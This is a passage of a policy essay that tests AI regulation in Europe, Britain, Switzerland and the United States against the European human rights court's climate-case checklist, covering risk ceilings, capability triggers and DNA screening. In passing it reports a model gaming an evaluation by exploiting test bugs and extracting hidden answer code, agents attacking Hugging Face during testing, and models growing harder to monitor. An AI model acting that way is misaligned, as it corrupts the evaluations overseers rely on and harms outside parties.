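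Koessler and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to identify the abilities at which the risk would be too high without safeguards. This resembles converting a temperature limit into a carbon budget in tonnes.

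In an example with invented numbers, the ceiling on the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic is one in 10,000 a year. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try to use a certain model to cause a pandemic, that the model would give each group a one in 1,000 chance of making and releasing a pathogen, and that one release in ten would lead to a pandemic. The yearly risk is 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 1,000, so the model exceeds the ceiling unless its safeguards stop at least nine groups in ten.

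An analyst who expected 100 groups to try would demand safeguards that stop 99 in 100. The remaining disagreement is about how many groups will try, and intelligence services may know something about that. Koessler and colleagues note that companies understand their models' abilities, while governments have the information about hostile groups and society's weak points. Neither can complete the calculation alone, which is a good reason for a public authority to take part.

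A state could set a target for the share of attacks that a model's safeguards stop. To measure this, a developer could hire experts to try to get forbidden help from the model and report how often they succeed. That rate can be measured, but it depends on how skilled the testers are and how long they try, so a model that withstands a week of attacks may fail after a month.

Safeguard results are also easy to combine wrongly. If a developer uses two filters that each miss one harmful request in 100, it may claim that only one in 10,000 gets past both. That is true only if the filters fail independently. If both miss the same requests, the combined system still misses one in 100.

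A compute cap would look most like a carbon budget. It would limit the total computing power that companies in a country may use to train AI models. Computing power is physical, it adds up across companies, and regulators can measure it. The EU AI Act already uses a compute threshold, which applies to each model rather than to a country's total. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

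The weakness of a cap on training compute is that compute is only loosely linked to harm. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. Under a national cap of 10^27 operations a year, companies could train a hundred models using 10^25 operations each or one model using all 10^27, and the single model would probably be far more dangerous. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

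| Candidate | Physical | Additive across companies | Measurable | Accepted assessor | Link to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | IPCC | Close |
| Yearly ceiling on catastrophe | No | Roughly, if risks are small and independent | No, only by estimate | None | Direct |
| Capability threshold | No | No | Partly, by testing | None | Partial |
| Safeguard performance | No | No | Partly, by testing | None | Partial |
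| Compute cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for its link to risk | Weak |

None of the AI candidates has all the properties of a carbon budget, and the ones that officials can measure best are the least informative about the danger. The lack of an accepted assessor might be the easiest gap to close, because governments could ask the experts behind the International AI Safety Report to publish ranges for the assumptions in risk models. They could do that without agreeing on the overall probability of a catastrophe.

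### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

A government could argue that a number based on such weak evidence would mislead people. Koessler and colleagues partly agree. They consider current risk estimates highly unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. They also warn that a ceiling gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes it easy to produce low estimates that sound plausible.

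The danger would be even greater in a human rights case. A government could show the Court a strict ceiling and a company's estimate just below it, and argue that it had done its duty. The judges could hardly check the estimate, and a claimant would have to argue against an official figure. A framework without numbers would at least make it obvious that the government did not know how large the risk was.

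The arguments for a numerical target mostly concern its effect on decisions. If a government fixes a ceiling in advance, a company cannot first measure the risk of its new model and then declare that amount acceptable. A common unit also lets officials see whether they are spending too much on one danger and too little on another. Without a ceiling, a company that releases a model still accepts some level of risk on everyone else's behalf, without anyone having to state how much.

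The Court's insistence on figures in the Swiss case partly carries over to AI, because the rest of the checklist depends on having something to measure. A state can show that it met its targets only if the targets are definite. An AI law that required companies to keep risks "low" would allow almost any result. A test with a clear pass mark, such as whether a model lets untrained people complete the critical steps of making a pathogen, would let a court see whether the state is doing what it promised, even if the law states no probability.

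The best use of a risk target at present is therefore to inform decisions without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A state could publish a ceiling with the assumptions behind it and use it to set capability thresholds and minimum standards for safeguards. Developers would have to comply with both, and the state would revise them when the estimates changed. To reduce manipulation, the regulator could have different assessors estimate different steps on the way to a disaster, so that none of them controlled the final figure.

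A state with such a system could fairly say that it had quantified its aims "otherwise" than through a budget. Uncertainty about the ceiling would not excuse a state for refusing to attempt one, because the Court has never required complete data before a government acts.

The Court could also review a state's figures without deciding which expert was right. As with the Swiss budget, it could ask whether the state fell short even on the most lenient estimate. Suppose a government had set a risk ceiling of one in 10,000 for each developer, and credible estimates for one company ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 500. Every estimate would exceed the ceiling, so the government could not defend its inaction by pointing to the disagreement. If the estimates ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000, only some would exceed it. The Court would then have to ask why the government had let the company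 continue, whether it had told the public about the higher estimates, and what it was doing to narrow the range.

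## Interim targets, proof, updating, timely action and adaptation

A ceiling on AI risk would achieve little if the government that set it took no further action. Requirements (b) to (e) in paragraph 550 of KlimaSeniorinnen concern what a state does after setting its overall figure. Paragraph 552 adds a duty to protect people from harm that is not prevented.

### Interim targets

Under paragraph 550(b), a state must set intermediate targets and pathways, "by sector or other relevant methodologies", that could in principle meet the overall goal on time. Under paragraph 549, these steps are needed to make the final goal feasible and to avoid leaving a disproportionate share of the work to people in later decades.

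Swiss law set no targets for 2025 to 2030, after which the new Climate Act would require an average cut of at least 64 per cent over ten years. Switzerland had told the other parties to the Paris Agreement that it expected a 35 per cent cut by 2025, but this did not satisfy the European Court of Human Rights, which wanted the targets in binding national law.

For AI, the natural equivalent of a sector is a type of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A state might promise, for example, that no company will release a model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its interim targets might then require the regulator to have trained testers within a year, and every developer to have secured its model weights within two. Fixed dates suit this work because the government controls the pace, but they are less suitable for safety rules when the need for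 a rule depends on what the newest models can do.

### How fast capabilities grow

The best-known measure of that pace is the time horizon published by METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its testers estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then calculate the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended.

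METR (2026), introducing a larger set of tasks in January, recalled that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*) in *m* months:

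| Time without a new rule | Growth at a seven-month doubling | Growth at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 3.5 years | 64 times | about 1,450 times |

The last row is the time between the Swiss government's climate bill of December 2017 and the bill's defeat in the June 2021 referendum, a period when Swiss emissions changed only slightly. The AI figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, and the measurements behind them have serious limits. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

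A separate dispute concerns how well the tasks represent real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

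OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at that modest level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months.

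Both readings may be right, since progress can be fast at low reliability but slow at high reliability. Progress at low reliability matters more for misuse, because a criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, while a company that hands work to an agent needs it to succeed nearly every time.

### Deadlines and triggers

A law can use a trigger instead of a date, so that a safeguard comes into force when a test shows that a model has reached a stated level of ability. The timing then adjusts if progress speeds up or stalls. But safeguards take time to build, so the trigger must be set well below the dangerous level. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, it could be set at about three tenths.

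It is difficult to know when a model has reached the trigger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to 15 to 25 months of progress at the growth rates above. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

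Companies already use triggers in their safety policies, and these have proved open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A state could deal with both problems in the law itself. It could require a safeguard on a fixed date or when a model reaches the trigger, whichever comes first, so that a failed test does not postpone the safeguard indefinitely. It could have a public authority decide whether a model has reached the trigger, and treat an inconclusive result as reaching it. Paragraph 550(b) refers to "time frames", which suggests dates, but its mention of "other relevant methodologies" arguably leaves room for triggers. A law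 that regulated models up to a certain ability and left the next level for later would still contain the same kind of gap as the Swiss law.

### Proof that developers comply

Paragraph 550(c) requires the authorities to "provide evidence showing whether they have duly complied", or are on the way to complying, with their targets. Switzerland had such evidence. Its own assessments showed that it had missed its 2020 target by almost half, which the government acknowledged. The Court took the shortfall as a sign that past action had been insufficient.

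An AI regulator has no counterpart to a national emissions inventory. To show that developers comply, it would need at least a list of each company's most capable models, safety test results and methods, and incident records. Someone the company does not control would have to check all of this.

Outsiders currently see mostly what developers let them see. METR (2026) based its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 partly on tests run during ten business days of remote access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it, and METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

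METR got much deeper access in the autumn, when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

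Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks by showing others how to go faster. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Paragraph 554(a) requires public access to the conclusions of relevant studies, not to all the data, so a government could inspect everything in confidence and publish its findings.

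A regulator that relies on a company's public report may miss doubts that appear only in the confidential version and could change its conclusion. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor.

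Inspectors would also have to examine unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased. The company finished training three of them between July and October 2026.

The state must provide the proof. If a government only forwarded developers' assurances to the European Court of Human Rights, it would not show whether the companies comply. It could hardly argue that compulsory reporting is unreasonable, because OpenAI itself says the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

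### Updating when tests stop being informative

Paragraph 550(d) adds a duty to update the targets "with due diligence, and based on the best available evidence". The judgment does not expressly tie any finding against Switzerland to this requirement, but Switzerland's failure to raise its 20 per cent target when the accepted warming limit fell to 1.5°C is closely relevant to it. The government's 2009 assessment, which assumed a limit of 2 to 2.4°C, had already shown the target to be too low.

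An AI test can become outdated in weeks, whereas the Swiss target took years. METR released its larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved so much of it that it was barely useful for distinguishing between them. In May, METR warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

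METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks and concludes that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America, so models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

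The best available evidence therefore changes when a test saturates. A model that passes every task in a test can do at least that much, but the result sets no upper limit on its abilities. A government that kept citing such a test as reassurance would not be using the best evidence, even if no better test existed. It would have to turn to other sources, such as incident reports, data on how developers use their own models, and the judgment of specialists who have worked with them.

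Due diligence would also mean commissioning the next test before the current one stops being useful. Writing a particular score into a statute would be unwise, because the method behind the score may change. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A statute could instead name the ability of concern, let the regulator choose the test, and require it to publish its reasons for each change.

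Updating can also lead a government to relax a rule. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what agents do in practice, some safeguards may come too early. A state could justifiably postpone them if it had good data, but not simply because the evidence was uncertain.

### Acting in good time

Paragraph 550(e) requires states to "act in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner". Switzerland's Climate Act failed this test even though it set targets for 2040 and 2050. Parliament passed it in September 2022, voters confirmed it in June 2023, and it was still not in force when the Court adopted its judgment in February 2024. The Court also doubted that the Act's promise of concrete measures "in good time" provided effective protection, given the "pressing urgency" of climate change.

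An AI law could easily contain the same weakness. Parliament might declare that developers must keep catastrophic risk low and authorise a minister to write the rules later. Based on the growth figures, after a two-year delay the models on the market would be far more capable than those the legislators had in mind. The pace may also increase, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI. A state could reduce the delay by passing default rules with the law, to apply until the regulator replaces them. It could also let the regulator suspend a release for a few weeks while investigating an unexpected result.

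A drawback of these powers is that officials would make decisions that parliament normally makes. Following the Court's distinction between aims and means, parliament could reasonably fix the outcome that the law must prevent, and the regulator could adjust tests and safeguards under review by the courts.

The Court's timetable is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In paragraph 556, the Court said it could consider developments that followed the Swiss proceedings, and it judged Swiss law as it stood in February 2024. In an AI case, it could likewise examine the current rules instead of the ones the claimant first challenged. A government could also fix its law while the case was pending, and many claimants would count that as a success.

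### How the Court weighs the requirements together

Under paragraph 551, the Court judges a state's record as a whole, so one shortcoming will "not necessarily" put a state in breach, but Switzerland had several.

A government with licensing, triggers and well-informed inspectors would probably not breach the Convention because one of its tests was out of date for a few months while it developed a replacement. The result could differ for a government that had adopted every item on the checklist but accepted developers' claims of compliance without checking them. That is formally one failure, but it undermines the other measures, because nobody could tell whether the state was meeting its targets or what evidence should guide the next update. The word "necessarily" allows the judges to treat such a failure as decisive.

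### Adaptation

Prevention will not stop all the harm from climate change, so paragraph 552 requires states to add adaptation measures against its "most severe or imminent consequences". States must apply these measures effectively, follow the best available evidence and consider people with particular needs. In the Swiss case this might have meant heat warnings and cool rooms for older people. The Court called adaptation measures "ancillary" and did not examine Switzerland's, because the failure to cut emissions was enough for a breach. By analogy, a state that hosts frontier AI developers could not use well-stocked hospitals as a substitute for supervising them.

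For AI, adaptation means protection that works even if a dangerous model is already in use. Cyber defence is the most immediate example. A state could require hospitals, banks and power grid operators to fix known software flaws quickly and keep tested backups. It could also use capable models to look for flaws in public systems before attackers do.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a defence against biological weapons. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies or produce it on benchtop machines, and someone building a pathogen with an AI model's help might need the same supplies. Drawing on an article in *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that on 5 November 2026 the United States adopted a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The government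 will phase in the rules over 340 days.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy but identified gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that it covers only sequences of 50 or more base pairs, the units of DNA, so a terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it does not cover machines already in use. The policy also leaves out buyers without federal funding, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend it to them.

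Numerical targets are easier to set for DNA screening than for most AI safety measures. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 20 per cent of suppliers did not screen, a buyer who tried five at random would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). They therefore also propose that governments and companies keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. The police could also learn of an attempt from a refused order.

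Under paragraph 552, a state would have to keep updating its screening system after installing it. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned with AI could get past the screening software that suppliers used, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The companies distributed fixes before the study appeared.

Emergency plans are for cases where other measures fail. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Adaptation is therefore easier to defend in court than most AI rules, because a government can prepare for an epidemic without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Court's case law also requires authorities to tell the public immediately about an imminent threat to health, so a plan would have to specify who issues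 the warning.

Adaptation helps least against a loss of control, because nobody could correct the system afterwards. It might still help at an early stage if the authorities had rehearsed shutting down a data centre or disconnecting infected networks.

### A state without a frontier developer

Most Council of Europe members host no frontier developer and so have no training runs to license. The Court still expects each state "to do its part", but its earlier cases adjust the duty to the source of the threat and how far the state can reduce it. Adaptation would therefore be these states' main duty.

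The checklist still gives that duty a structure. A government could set dates by which DNA suppliers must screen every order and hospitals must complete an emergency exercise. It could also let foreign test results trigger deadlines. For example, if a foreign institute reported that a new model finds software flaws as well as an expert, operators of essential services might have a fixed number of weeks to check their systems. The government would need staff who can read such reports, but it would not need to be able to run the tests itself.

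Proof would be easier than for a state that supervises AI laboratories, because the evidence would not come from AI companies. Officials could place disguised test orders with DNA suppliers and count how many suppliers detect them, or hire specialists to try to break into a hospital network.

A small state may plead lack of money, and the Court would not impose a disproportionate burden, but states can share much of this work. Hindustan Times suggests that India could sell screening upkeep to foreign laboratories as an affordable service, and European states could organise something similar among themselves. They may also benefit from rules made elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions for market access may spread screening worldwide without a treaty. A European government could not rely on that alone, since the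 new American policy does not protect against a supplier that sells only to European customers.

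## European, British, Swiss and American AI laws against the checklist

In December 2026 the EU had the only law in force in Europe that was written for the most capable AI models. The United Kingdom was using a cybersecurity bill to address some of the dangers of these models, and Switzerland had not yet put draft AI rules out for consultation. One can compare the three by whether the law names the catastrophic harm, who decides how much protection people get, and whether the law provides for dated steps, independent proof, updating, sanctions and adaptation. California and New York have passed laws on the same subject that are useful comparisons, but those laws cannot breach the Convention because it does not bind the United States.

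### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and protect the models against theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect.

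The Act states these duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it in some other adequate way. The Code is not binding law, although the duties it details are. This matters because the European Court of Human Rights wanted Swiss climate targets in the binding framework.

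The Code names the catastrophic harms more clearly than the Act, whose definition of systemic risk is much wider. The Code requires signatories to examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Neither text sets a level of protection. Under the Code, each company divides a danger into tiers, defined in measurable terms such as what the model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must hold back a model that falls outside them until it has reduced the risk. The AI Office can question these choices, but it has no official minimum to compare them with. The climate equivalent would be Switzerland asking each cement works to work out its own carbon budget.

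The dates in the Act determine when duties begin, not how safe models must be by then. The Code comes closer to interim targets because under it companies are asked to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The next tier resembles a trigger, except that the company both chooses it and forecasts when its models will reach it.

On proof, the Code asks for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. On updating, companies must review their safety frameworks every year, and the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law.

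The Act is least clear about models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, while Article 55 tells companies to address risks that arise from development. A company that used a powerful model only internally could argue that the Act did not cover it. The evidence of danger is strongest at this stage, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

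### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Only the Commission can use these powers against model developers, while national authorities supervise most other parts of the Act.

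According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

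That is a fast start compared with the years of delay that the Court criticised in *Cannavacciuolo*, but a request for information is only a first step towards proof. In July the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, and they want the Commission to go on from questions to evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

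The power to check developers' claims would not satisfy paragraph 550(c), on proof of compliance, until the Commission had used it.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

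Most of the postponed rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, because the duties for general-purpose models kept their dates. The exception is the rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. The delay therefore weakens adaptation more than prevention. It also differs from the gap in Swiss climate law because, as Legal 500 points out, legislators fixed the new dates rather than making them depend on when the standards are ready.

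The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

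This shows that EU legislators can set a binding protective aim for AI without specifying a numerical probability. The same wording could cover models that help untrained people make pathogens, but no such rule exists. The EU has specified an unacceptable outcome for sexual images, but for mass death it requires companies to assess and mitigate the risk.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, has no statute on frontier AI. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the subject, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. A government spokesperson accepted that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

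The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models with the developers' agreement, but that agreement may not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October the Institute resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A foreign government was therefore able to interrupt British policy's main source of independent evidence. A British law requiring models to be tested before sale in the country would not remove that obstacle, but it would make it illegal to sell an untested model there.

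The most detailed official criticism came from a committee of MPs on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when official and company assessments differ. They listed ten gaps in British protection, and most of them match a requirement on the Court's checklist:

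- Britain has no definition of acceptable harms and no risk thresholds, which corresponds to quantification.
- It has no legal power to demand access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no requirement to produce safety evidence before release, which corresponds to proof.
- Companies do not have to report incidents, so the government lacks some of the evidence it needs for updating.
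- No authority can restrict or halt the release of a model, which bears on timely action.

The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause risky training and prohibit releases. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the result. This division closely follows the distinction between aims and means, although the committee did not base it on the Court's judgment.

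The government has preferred to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services. It had resisted a House of Lords proposal for a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, which also describes a peer's attempt to give AISI statutory powers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend the bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that his plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

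A week later the government tabled an amendment that goes further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the plan, explains that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The power depends on who uses a model. If an energy company or a data centre builds on the model, its developer can count as a critical supplier. Taken literally, the power would not cover a very dangerous model that no essential service used, including one still in training in a London laboratory. The details will come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

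Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. Because the Court looks at how a government reached its decision, this haste could count against it in a case about the clause. The haste would matter less if the later consultation were thorough and still open to changes.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself. He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, and promised a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement mentions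 no domestic bill on frontier AI. A claimant would quote the announcement to show that the government knew of the danger and had stated an aim but had not put it into British law.

Britain has done more on adaptation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and that teams using frontier AI had found more than 400 software flaws in public systems, which officials then repaired. The Court asks for measurable results of this kind.

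### Switzerland

Switzerland has chosen to base its AI rules on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which it signed in March 2025. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, reported on its progress. General rules will cover only areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and discrimination, and the government will make other changes sector by sector where possible, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Industry guidelines and voluntary commitments will cover the rest.

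The binding part goes to public consultation in spring 2027; the original deadline was the end of 2026. The government then has to send a bill to parliament, and opponents can force a referendum on the law that parliament adopts, as they did with the climate law that voters rejected in 2021. The Bern University of Applied Sciences publication *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* notes that the Framework Convention applies mainly to state bodies. A Swiss law that did little more than carry out the convention might therefore have little effect on private developers.

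These plans do not mention mass death or loss of control. Swiss politicians have raised extreme risks mainly in connection with the next international AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger house of parliament, want the meeting to focus on those risks, while the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants minimal regulation to avoid holding back innovation.

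The Federal Council's position has shifted somewhat. On 13 November it rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Six days later it was willing to accept other motions that would instruct it to work at the summit towards international minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. It gave no reasons, and the National Council still has to vote (cash.ch, *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*).

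If parliament adopts those motions, Switzerland will have an official aim of sorts, but it will concern what other countries should agree to. People in Switzerland would have no new protection until the government changed Swiss law or an international agreement took effect. The lack of a licensing system is less serious there than in Britain because no leading frontier developer is based in Switzerland. It matters more that the published plans, as reported, contain no measures with set dates against AI-assisted pathogens or attacks on essential services.

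### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic harm more precisely than any European law. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

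These figures describe how large a disaster has to be, but not how likely it may be before the state intervenes. Large developers must publish a safety framework with their own risk thresholds, follow it and review it every year. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU Act addresses the danger from internal use less clearly. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

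California's law does not require an outside audit or give the state power to stop a release. Its maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation. The EU's ceiling is 3 per cent of yearly turnover, which would be 600 million dollars for a company with a turnover of 20 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in most respects but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to three million dollars. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have put a protective aim, though a vague one, into binding law. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that dropped the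 ban and moved the law closer to California's disclosure model.

### The laws side by side

The answers below describe the law as of December 2026. "Partly" means a law addresses the question but leaves out something the Court would probably look for.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | United Kingdom | Switzerland | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
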